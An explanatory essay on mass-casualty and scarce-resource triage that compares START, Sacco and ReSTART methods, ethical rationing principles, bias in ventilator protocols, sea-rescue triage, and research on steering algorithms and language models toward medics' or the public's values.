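Under START, the team treats the urgent patient first, but treating the less urgent patient first saves more people on average, because waiting lowers the urgent patient's chance of survival by 0.2 and the less urgent patient's by 0.4. The best order depends on how much waiting lowers each patient's chance, not on whose chance is higher. If the less urgent patient could wait safely, with a 0.8 chance of survival when treated second, treating the urgent patient first would be better, with 1.1 expected survivors instead of 1.0. If a second team arrived, the teams could treat both patients at once, for 1.2 expected survivors.

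### The Sacco Triage Method

The Sacco Triage Method, named after one of its developers, turns this reasoning into an optimization problem. Navin, Sacco and McGill (2009), in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, describe a version for soldiers. Responders give each patient from 0 to 4 points for breathing, pulse and response to commands or pain, so a score of 12 is normal and 0 means no response at all. A computer then looks for the plan that will

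maximize Σ P_s(t) × V_s(t), subject to Σ_s V_s(t) ≤ R(t) and Σ_t V_s(t) ≤ n_s

where V_s(t) is the number of patients with score s who leave in period t, and P_s(t) is their chance of survival if they leave then. R(t) is the number of patients the vehicles can carry in that period, and n_s is the number of patients with score s. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves in seconds.

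For gunshot and similar wounds, the method's estimates include these:

| Score at the scene | Survival if moved now | Survival if moved after 30 minutes | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 71% | 0 points |
| 7 | 54% | 23% | 31 points |
| 6 | 37% | 13% | 24 points |
| 4 | 13% | 4% | 9 points |
| 2 | 4% | 1% | 3 points |

Patients who score 7 should therefore go first. Those who score 8 are only slightly better off, but the estimates say they can wait.

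Navin and colleagues simulated incidents with 60 patients, assuming that START would class scores of 2 to 4 as immediate and 6 to 8 as delayed. With ten patients at each of these six scores, about 18.6 would survive if everyone left at once. START has no rule for choosing within a category, so its results cover a range:

| Patients moved per half hour | Expected survivors, Sacco | Expected survivors, START |
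|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.0 | 10.5 to 12.2 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 5.2 to 7.9 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 0.8 to 4.3 |

(The article attributes the largest gains to a milder mix of patients, but it has mixed up the labels in its own results. The number who would survive with unlimited transport shows that the largest gains come from the shortage of vehicles.)

With the fewest vehicles, responders using START spend the first two and a half hours moving people who had at most a 13% chance of survival to begin with, while the others deteriorate. The size of the gain is less certain, because the simulations scored both methods with the same survival estimates that the Sacco program used to make its plan, so they could not show what happens when those estimates are wrong. Navin and colleagues also worked for the company that sells the Sacco method.

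The estimated chance of survival at each score has a solid basis, since it comes from thousands of patients in a Pennsylvania trauma registry. The rates of deterioration come from eleven trauma care experts, because hospitals do not leave badly injured people untreated to measure their decline. Each expert guessed how scores would fall every half hour for six hours, saw the others' anonymous guesses and reasons, and guessed again. The program used the median. The best order of treatment depends mostly on these guesses, because they determine how much each patient's chance of survival falls while waiting.

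One practical objection is that someone must collect every patient's score and send it to a computer before the ambulances leave. *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents* (Mills, 2012) cites a review of the response to a bridge collapse. The review concluded that the method would not have helped because crews would have driven off before anyone had entered the data. Another objection is that the resulting order can be hard to follow. One published example prioritized the scores in the order 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3.

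Navin and colleagues addressed part of this problem with printed rules worked out in advance. If gunshot victims will take 90 minutes to reach treatment, those with scores of 7, 6 and 5 go first. In the team's simulations, these rules came within 6% of the computed optimum. Scoring patients may not be a great obstacle. In an exercise that Navin's team ran with 99 actors and mannequins, crews scored patients correctly 91.7% of the time with the Sacco method and 71.0% with START, according to the review *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. The crews still preferred START, wrongly believing it was more accurate.

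### A rule that counts the ambulances

Mills developed a different method with Nilay Tanık Argon and Serhan Ziya, who supervised the dissertation. The method, ReSTART, keeps START's categories and changes only the order in which patients are transported. The three later published it in *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents*.

In one of five scenarios, Mills estimates the chance of survival after t minutes as

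immediate: 0.40 / (1 + (t/59)^1.47)
delayed: 0.77 / (1 + (t/140)^2.29)

| Minutes before transport | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 77% |
| 60 | 20% | 67% |
| 120 | 10% | 45% |
| 180 | 7% | 28% |

In the first hour, immediate patients' chance of survival falls by 20 percentage points and delayed patients' by 10. In the second hour, immediate patients lose only 9 more points, because most of their chance has already gone, while delayed patients lose 22. At 51 minutes, delayed patients begin to lose faster than immediate patients. Mills proved that, with survival curves of this shape, the best plan moves all the delayed patients in one unbroken block, with immediate patients going before it, after it, or both.

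A simple approximation centres the block on the crossing point. If there are n delayed patients and K ambulances, and each round trip takes θ minutes, the block lasts nθ/K minutes and should start at

τ = 51 − ½ × nθ/K

If τ is negative, the delayed patients go first. If the crews can clear all the immediate patients before τ, the rule gives the same order as START. With 20 patients in each category and round trips of 30 minutes, the result depends on the number of ambulances:

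| Ambulances | Time to move all the delayed patients | τ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 minutes | −9 | All delayed patients first |
| 10 | 60 minutes | 21 | Immediate for 21 minutes, then delayed, then the remaining immediate |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 36 | All immediate patients first, as in START |

With five ambulances, the curves predict about 14 survivors if the delayed patients go first and 10 under START. With twenty, START's order is slightly better, at about 21 survivors compared with 20.

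Mills tested the rule in 7,500 simulated incidents with 50 patients each, random travel times and 5, 10 or 15 ambulances. On average, the rule never did worse than START. With five ambulances, it reduced deaths among immediate and delayed patients by 0.7% to 6.8%, depending on the scenario. With fifteen, the reduction was at most 1.2%. These gains are much smaller than those Navin and colleagues reported, partly because Mills's immediate patients had a better chance of survival, so following START wasted less effort on them.

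The gains remained when Mills added triage mistakes and patients whom rescuers could not free at once. In the scenario above, with five ambulances, the improvement fell from 6.8% to between 5.7% and 6.3%. Errors of up to 10% in the survival curves' parameters also made little difference. But the curves are more uncertain than that. They are based on the Sacco team's estimates and one emergency physician's judgment of how the scores match START's categories. Across Mills's five scenarios, the crossing point ranges from 8 to 71 minutes. With ten ambulances in the example, a crossing point of 8 minutes would mean taking the delayed patients first, while one of 71 minutes would mean taking immediate patients for the first 41 minutes.

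A commander without a reliable curve can still follow START's order when there are plenty of vehicles, and has more reason to take delayed patients early as vehicles become scarcer. An even simpler version of the rule uses only the total number of immediate and delayed patients. With ten ambulances and the curves above, the commander follows START for up to 34 such patients and takes the delayed patients first if there are more.

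### Four patients and one bed

The Sacco and ReSTART methods both maximize expected survivors. In the example with one team, this means treating the less urgent patient first, which raises that patient's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers the urgent patient's from 0.3 to 0.1. A medic who gave the urgent patient's survival more than twice the weight of the other's would treat the urgent patient first. That weighting is a value judgment, so it cannot be proved wrong with survival data.

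Philosophers have defended several other aims. Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and four patients who need it. One, a 20-year-old, has a chronic illness that will shorten their life even if they recover.

| Patient's age | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Years left after recovery | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 40% | 15 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
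| 35 | 20% | 65% | 45 | 0.45 | 20.3 |
| 40 | 0% | 20% | 40 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| 70 | 30% | 90% | 12 | 0.60 | 7.2 |

Each principle puts a different patient first, except the lottery, which has no ranking:

| Principle | Order of priority, by age |
|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 70, 35, 20, 40 |
| Save the most life-years | 35, 40, 70, 20 |
| Help the worst off, meaning the sickest | 40, 20, 35, 70 |
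| Help the worst off, meaning those who have lived least | 20, 35, 40, 70 |
| Give equal chances | A 25% chance each |

Someone who did not know which of the four patients they would be should want the hospital to save the most lives, because their chance of surviving would be 30% if the bed went to the 70-year-old and about 25% if the hospital drew lots. Saving the most lives also gives every life the same weight, whatever the person's age or position.

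But the patients do know who they are, and the 40-year-old will certainly die without the bed. John Taurek made this kind of objection in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each, and proposed tossing a coin. None of the five would lose more than the one would, and he denied that losses to different people add up to a larger loss, since nobody suffers the total.

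T. M. Scanlon replied in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a coin toss seems fair when there is one person on each side, because their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, that person can reasonably complain that their life made no difference to the decision. This reply is strong when everyone has the same amount at stake, but it does not directly show that a 60-point gain for one patient should beat a 20-point gain for another. However, a hospital that faced this choice a hundred times would save about 60 people by giving the bed to whoever gained most and 39 by lottery. The 21 additional people who would die under the lottery could make the same complaint.

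**Most life-years.** Treatment can only prolong a life, so it seems strange to ignore whether it gives someone two years or fifty. The principle explains why many people think a death at 20 is worse than one at 80. John Harris objected in *The Value of Life* (1985) that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, however long that may be. Counting years also penalizes anyone whose illness or disability shortens life. In the example, the 20-year-old comes last because of a chronic illness that already shortens their life.

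**Priority to the worst off.** In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Derek Parfit set out the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike a demand for equality, this view gives no reason to harm one person just to bring them level with another. Applying it requires deciding who is worst off. If it is the sickest patient, the bed goes to the 40-year-old, who has only a one in five chance even with treatment. If it is the person who has had the least life, the bed goes to the 20-year-old. Parfit's view does not require absolute priority for the worst off, so the size of the benefit still counts. To choose the 40-year-old over the 70-year-old, the hospital would have to give each percentage point of the 40-year-old's survival more than three times the weight it gives the 70-year-old's.

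**Equal chances.** A lottery treats people as equals when their claims are equal, and leaves no room for favouritism or prejudice. The medic also does not have to judge whose life is worth more. However, the expected number of lives saved by the bed falls from 0.60 to 0.39. John Broome, in *Fairness* (1990), argued that a lottery can be fair even when claims are only roughly equal, and that stronger claims may deserve better odds. If the four patients' odds were proportional to how much each would gain, the 70-year-old would have a 39% chance of the bed and the 40-year-old 13%, and the expected number of lives saved would rise to 0.45.

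In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel concluded that no single principle is enough and that a fair system has to combine several. This seems right, but combining principles requires weights, and people who accept the same principles can disagree about the weights. Crews at a crash scene also have little time to find out patients' ages, illnesses and life expectancy, which the other principles require. The case for saving the most lives is therefore stronger there than in a hospital.

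### Ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, American states wrote or revised protocols in case ventilators and intensive care beds ran out. Most aimed to save as many lives as possible and used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to predict survival. This score gives 0 to 4 points for trouble in each of six systems (lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain), for a total between 0 (best) and 24 (worst). Doctors designed it to track patients already in intensive care, not to decide whom to admit.

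Protocols divided the scores into priority tiers with different cut-offs. A patient who scored 7 was in the second tier under a protocol from Pennsylvania but in the top tier under those from New York and Maryland. A patient who scored 13 was in the lowest tier in Pennsylvania and New York but not in Maryland.

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, checked the score against 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had almost the same spread of scores, so a check on how many of each group fell into each tier would have found little wrong. But in the top tier, fewer Black patients died:

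| Protocol | Scores in the top tier | Deaths among White patients | Deaths among Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 5.7% | 4.6% |

The score therefore overestimated the risk of death for many Black patients. One likely cause is the kidney component, which uses the level of creatinine in the blood. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with equally good kidney function, and they are more likely to have long-term kidney disease, which raises the score much as sudden kidney failure does. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two similar scores also predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

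To estimate the effect on triage, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the change needed for those who qualified for treatment to have the same hospital-adjusted death rate as the White patients who qualified. By that standard, in a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets treatment, the Pennsylvania protocol would have wrongly excluded 15.6% of Black patients. In a mild shortage, when only the lowest tier goes without, it would have wrongly excluded 2.3%, more than half of all the Black patients it excluded.

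These counts may be too high. A cut-off affects the patients close to it, but the method compares averages over everyone who qualifies, including the many with very low scores. If one group has more mild cases, its average death rate will be lower even when the score is accurate for everyone. Just below the cut-off for a mild shortage, at scores of 9 to 11, Black patients died slightly more often than White patients (26.2% compared with 23.8%), though the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the score misjudges Black patients is much firmer than the evidence for how many it would have wrongly excluded.

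### Adding age to the score

SOFA may also be a poor guide for everyone. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals during the pandemic, about 90% of whom had COVID-19. They developed their models on twelve of the hospitals and tested them on the other ten. In the test hospitals, they paired patients who died with patients who survived and measured how often the one who died had the worse score, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. The result was 54% for SOFA, 51% for New York's three tiers and 62% for a score that added age.

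Without age, the errors were large at both ends. SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for those over 80, and 31% died. The combined score is

0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA of 10 gets 13.1, and a 70-year-old with a SOFA of 4 gets 17.5. The 30-year-old therefore goes first, whereas New York's tiers would put the 70-year-old first.

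Many states had removed age from their protocols or reduced its role after the federal Office for Civil Rights warned in 2020 against denying care because of stereotypes about age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the law allows using age to estimate what can't be measured directly, in this case the chance of surviving the illness. Courts have not settled the question. An 80-year-old may still lose a ventilator because of age under Hermsen and colleagues' score, but the score uses age only as evidence about survival. It gives no extra credit for the years a young patient has ahead, so someone who rejects the life-years principle could accept it.

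Adding age to SOFA did not remove the racial error. Among Black patients in the test hospitals, 12.0% died, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the combined score predicted 13.4%. Among Hispanic patients, 8.9% died, while SOFA predicted 13.2% and the combined score predicted 11.9%, though there were only 58 of these patients.

### What a ventilator protocol could save

Another problem with both scores is that they predict who will survive with treatment, while saving the most lives requires knowing how much treatment improves each patient's chance of survival. Suppose one patient has a 95% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 80% with only an oxygen mask, while another has 75% and 5%. The first patient would get the better score, but the ventilator would raise the second patient's chance by 70 percentage points and the first's by only 15. Protocols limit this error by restricting the choice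 to patients who would normally get a ventilator, which rules out many who could manage without one.

A French protocol addressed it more directly by giving priority to patients who were likely to die without critical care and likely to survive with it. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* estimated what would have happened if hospitals had applied it to 225 COVID-19 patients during a lasting shortage. Withholding or withdrawing care from the lowest-priority group would have caused 32 deaths but freed 1,225 days of intensive care, enough to treat 92 other patients. Of those, 60 would have survived, for a net gain of 28 lives.

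Taurek's objection applies to those 32 people, some of whom would have lost a bed they already had. The estimate also assumes that another high-priority patient is always waiting. If doctors applied the protocol before beds ran out, the 32 people would die without the 60 others being saved as a result. None of the 22 hospitals in the American study by Hermsen and colleagues ran out of ventilators or activated its crisis protocol, so there is no record of how the SOFA tiers would have worked there.

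### Reserving places for some groups

Even a perfectly accurate triage score could leave a poor district worse off if its residents fall ill more often and arrive sicker. Miller and colleagues discuss one response, a reserve system. The hospital sets aside some ventilators for a particular category of patients, such as those from disadvantaged postal districts, and uses the score only to rank patients within each category.

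The effect of a reserve depends on an easily overlooked detail. Suppose three of ten ventilators are reserved for patients from disadvantaged districts, who rank 3rd, 6th, 9th, 12th and 14th by score.

| Which ventilators the hospital fills first | Ranks of the disadvantaged patients who get one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 3, 6, 9 | 3 |
| The three reserved ones | 3, 6, 9 | 3 |
| The seven open ones | 3, 6, 9, 12, 14 | 5 |

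If the hospital fills the reserved ventilators first, they go to patients who would have got one anyway, and the reserve doesn't change who is treated. If it fills the open ones first, the patients ranked 3rd and 6th get two of the open ventilators, and the reserve helps three more people from the same districts. The patients ranked 8th and 10th then go without. Two officials who both promise a 30% reserve could therefore mean quite different policies.

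The main objection to a reserve is that more people may die, because patients with a worse predicted chance of survival replace those with a better one. This loss is overstated if the score underrates patients in the reserved category. But a reserve is a crude way to correct a biased score, since it helps the same number of people however large the error is. Correcting the score's kidney component would fix the error itself, and officials could then decide separately how much extra help to give disadvantaged districts.

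### People in the water

Rescuers at sea face the same choice when more people are in the water than they can pull out at once. The Cranston Inquiry wanted rescue services to adopt HM Coastguard's Multiple Persons in Water Triage Tool for such cases.

Triage in the water differs from triage on land because a crew can hardly count breaths or press a fingernail from the deck of a lifeboat, and people's chances can change within minutes. Suppose a crew finds three people and needs ten minutes to recover each one:

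| Person | Survival if recovered now | Survival if recovered in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiring swimmer without a lifejacket | 80% | 10% |
| Person floating in a lifejacket | 95% | 90% |
| Unresponsive person, face down | 10% | 0% |

The crew should recover the swimmer first, because waiting would lower the swimmer's chance of survival by 70 percentage points. The unresponsive person is in the worst condition but would lose only 10 points by waiting. The crew can also throw the swimmer a float, an option with no close equivalent in an ambulance queue. If the float raised the swimmer's chance after ten minutes to 75%, the swimmer would lose only 5 points by waiting, and the crew should recover the unresponsive person first.

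According to the Department for Transport, the RNLI has introduced the tool to all its lifeboat crews, and government-hired vessels in the Channel also use it. In March 2026, HM Coastguard shared it with independent lifeboats and the company that flies its rescue helicopters. Crews tried it in large live exercises in 2024 and 2025, and the department planned another test for October 2026. Exercises can test whether crews can follow the procedure under pressure, but not whether its order saves more people, because the volunteers in the water are not in real danger of drowning.

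The inquiry also asked the department to consider proposing such a tool to the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. The department decided against a separate proposal because the international search and rescue manual already refers to guidance that endorses the British tool.

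## Fitting a triage algorithm to a person's values

Experienced medics can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whom to treat first, just as different rationing principles lead to different choices of patient for the same hospital bed. An optimizing program needs an objective, and these cases have no agreed answer to derive it from. In 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a program called In the Moment that takes the objective from a person. Researchers measure how a trusted decision-maker tends to choose, then make an algorithm choose the same way.

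Developers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with ones that people agree are right. DARPA (2022) argued that this is impossible when experts disagree, so its In the Moment program tests whether people would delegate their decisions to the algorithm. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), the program's manager at the time, defines trust as this willingness to delegate. In *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), DARPA anticipates both fully automated systems and systems that a person can override.

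### From a medic's choices to a profile

The program describes people by attributes, which are tendencies that could lead two experts to choose differently. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, the evaluation team's slides, list four:

| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
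| Affiliation focus | Favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

Earlier studies used two other attributes: volume of life, which means saving as many people as possible, and quality of life, which means favouring patients who are likely to recover with good function. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team measured them. A medic reads a short scenario, called a probe, which might describe two casualties, and picks one of several actions. Each probe targets one attribute. The answers to many probes form the medic's profile, which the team stores as a probability distribution to show both the medic's average tendency and how consistent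 the medic is.

The algorithm answers probes too, and an alignment score measures how closely its distribution matches the medic's. The team based the score on a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the medic makes each kind of choice with probability p, the algorithm makes it with probability q, and m is the average of the two, the divergence is

D = ½ Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q/m)

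The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a medic favours the patient with the better chance of survival in 80% of probes, an algorithm that does so in 70% has a divergence of 0.01, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

This measure compares overall patterns, not individual decisions. If a medic and an algorithm each favour the patient more likely to survive half the time, their divergence is zero, even if they disagree on every probe. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm would make the same choice as the medic for a particular patient.

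### Steering a language model to the profile

The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the profile in the prompt. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured. The thief's injuries are worse, and the unsteered model selects the thief for treatment first. When prompted to focus strongly on moral desert, the model selects the other person first, citing that person's "moral merit".

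Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, developed a method in which the model scores the options but does not choose between them. For each attribute, the prompt contains a definition and five similar scenarios that people have already scored. The model writes a short rationale and gives every option a score from 0 to 1. It can repeat this five times, and the program averages the scores. The program then picks the option a that will

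minimize √(Σ (s_k(a) − t_k)²)

where s_k(a) is the option's score on attribute k and t_k is the profile's value for that attribute.

Suppose a soldier from the medic's own unit has attacked a civilian, and both are hurt. Medic A's profile is 0.7 for merit focus and 0.6 for affiliation focus, and medic B's is 0.5 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from A | Distance from B |
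|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Treat the civilian | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

The program treats the civilian first for medic A and the soldier first for medic B.

The objective function here is closeness to a person's profile, and it can be misspecified like any other. The formula gives a gap of 0.1 in merit focus the same weight as a gap of 0.1 in affiliation focus, although the medic may care much more about one than the other. It also ignores survival unless one of the attributes captures it. If the scores stayed the same but the soldier were bleeding to death and the civilian had only a broken wrist, the program would still put the civilian first for medic A, even though medic A would probably strongly object.

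Adams and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that were not about triage. One covered moral questions, with attributes such as care, fairness and loyalty. The other covered the quality of chatbot answers, with attributes such as correctness and length. The test was how often each method picked the answer whose human ratings were closest to a target profile:

| Questions | Model | Profile described in the prompt | Scoring method |
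|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Answer quality | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Answer quality | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Even the best result gets nearly a third of the choices wrong, compared with about half for random guessing. Current models are far more capable and might do much better. Kitware (2025), the contractor that developed the method, also applied it to the program's triage scenarios and reports that it made decisions easier to steer and interpret.

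### Would medics delegate to it?

In the first test, with 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute, volume or quality of life. They used about 12 probes per attribute, although their preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50.

The next study added estimates of each casualty's injury severity to make the tradeoffs clearer. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were weak. The team developed a new way to score profiles by comparing a person's answers with those of a larger reference group. When they applied it to the same data, the link appeared for both attributes. Because the researchers changed the scoring after seeing the weak result, this finding needs confirmation with new participants.

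McVay and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They recruited 75 US military participants, mostly combat medics, and analysed the results of 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions by an algorithm steered close to their profile, one steered away from it, and one with no steering. The steered algorithms matched their target profiles significantly better than the unsteered ones on each of the four attributes, on several pairs of attributes, and on full four-attribute profiles taken from real participants.

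Participants trusted an algorithm more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. Alignment seems more strongly linked to delegation. A one-point rise in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned algorithm by 2.75, which would turn an even split into 73% to 27%. Participants who had to choose between the aligned and unsteered algorithms chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

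The 85% refers to medics' preference for aligned over baseline algorithms, which is what the evaluators measured. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the program's target this way, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%. The evaluation did not measure how many decisions medics would delegate, because even a medic who would never let software decide had to pick one of the two algorithms.

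People often keep control when they can. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could accept an AI system's help, check it or reject it. They delegated fully in 12% of 392 trials. They kept control 79% of the time even when they reported high trust.

The comparison with an unsteered algorithm also doesn't show that medics prefer an algorithm fitted to their own values. If most medics dislike ranking patients by merit, for example, they might choose an algorithm steered to the average medic over the unsteered one just as often. Testing each medic's own profile against the average one would show whether the individual fit matters. McVay and colleagues report that the gap between steered and unsteered algorithms was larger than the differences among the human participants, so one shared profile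 might be enough.

Knowing that the decision-maker is a machine may also change the result. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' studies did not know whether a person or an AI had made the decisions. *Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) found that people consider humans more morally trustworthy than AI, but less capable. Blinding participants isolates the effect of the decisions themselves, but it may overstate how willingly medics would delegate ethical choices to a system they knew was software. The UK government's defence laboratory, Dstl, also hid the AI's identity when it tested the approach on British military medics in October 2025. Dstl announced the trials in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026, before the analysis was complete.

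### How language models choose without a profile

A model isn't neutral just because no one has steered it. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the cut-off formula for urgent responses in reverse to work out how much more heavily each model's decisions weigh a missed emergency than a needless visit. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department.

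They reused the scenarios from the ChatGPT Health study and counted only the clearest emergencies. ChatGPT Health had missed about half of these and raised false alarms for about 10% of the non-emergencies. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies. Yet all the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, were good at telling the cases apart, assigning a higher probability to the emergency in at least 95% of pairs of one emergency and one non-emergency.

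The researchers conclude that much of the difference lay in how the systems weighed missed emergencies against needless visits. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, GPT-5-mini caught about 50% more emergencies with no increase in needless visits. Weighting does not explain the whole difference, because at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than could have been caught using GPT-5-mini's probability estimates.

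Without instructions, all the models gave more weight to missed emergencies than to needless visits, but how much more depended on the model and on how much it reasoned before answering. A hospital that switched models, or turned reasoning off to save money, could change its triage policy without meaning to.

Stating the priorities in the prompt does not always solve this. GPT-5.4 followed requested cost ratios closely. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to them with reasoning turned off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than requested. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its ratio, then use cases its own clinicians have reviewed to find the cut-off that best achieves it. The ratio is then the hospital's policy rather than one medic's habits, and other people can read it and object.

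A model's preference between two patients can also depend on which other patients are in the comparison. In the 2026 study *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, a Qwen model ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint in a list of ten items but chose the ear complaint in 199 of 200 direct comparisons. A profile measured with pairs of patients might therefore fail to predict how the same model would rank ten.

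### Asking the public for the weights

Another option is to ask people who might one day be patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. A program looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets allow the same number, so the program has to choose between patients on some other basis.

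The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics should and should not count. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health, although the researchers had mentioned age as an example. They then described eight imaginary patients and asked another 289 people to choose between them in all 28 possible pairs. From the answers, they gave each patient a score p, such that the chance of a respondent choosing patient i over patient j is

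p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Four of the eight patients show the range:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1 |
| Aged 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Aged 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

By this formula, about 81% of respondents would choose the first patient over the second. The scores reflect how many people prefer a patient, not how strongly, so this does not mean that respondents value the first patient's life four times as much. If 99 out of 100 people slightly preferred a 30-year-old to a 31-year-old, the scores would differ by a factor of 99. A program that treated the scores in the table as the relative values of patients' lives would give up transplants for about 360 patients like the last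 one to save one like the first.

Freedman and colleagues avoided this by using the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the highest-scoring set of swaps that achieves it. In five-year simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the top group found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom group. Most of the effect fell on patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Scores that were almost equal but kept the same order produced nearly the same results, so the ranking mattered much more than their exact values.

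A single set of scores also hides disagreement among respondents. If half the public gives the most weight to a patient's age and the other half to a patient's drinking, the average may represent neither group. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses this problem.

### Objections to copying people's values

An algorithm that closely matches an expert's values may also copy the expert's prejudices. If a medic favours their own unit, the software could repeat that preference wherever the military used it, not just with that medic's patients. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that a profile giving heavy weight to quality of life could lower the priority of patients with severe disabilities. Prioritising patients by affiliation or merit also raises a legal problem, because Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine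 the order in which wounded soldiers are treated.

Supporters can reply that measuring a bias makes it easier to correct. A supervisor might not notice that a medic favours their own unit, but could see an affiliation score of 0.9. Cohn and colleagues also want standard medical rules to limit what a profile can do. The supporters' reply is a good one if someone decides in advance which attributes may influence treatment. For instance, measuring affiliation focus could help train medics even if no algorithm should ever act on it.

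Both approaches also rely on choices made in imaginary cases. People spent an average of seven minutes on the kidney survey, or about 15 seconds per comparison, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. McVay and colleagues tested their profiles in virtual reality and found that the profiles predicted the order in which participants treated and evacuated casualties. This is encouraging, but participants were in no real danger, so the experiment was a weak test of how medics weigh their own safety.

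When people's stated choices differ from their real ones, the stated choices may be the better guide if the aim is to do what people want on reflection. For example, a medic under fire might treat the loudest patient first and think, once calm, that this was a mistake. The evaluators would need to ask medics which choices they stand by, as well as which they would make.

The most serious problem is that willingness to delegate does not show that an algorithm deserves trust. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of participants giving an AI a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when it had made the same choice as they had. But agreeing with an untrained person does not show that an AI triages well, and trained medics may also trust an algorithm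 that shares their mistakes.

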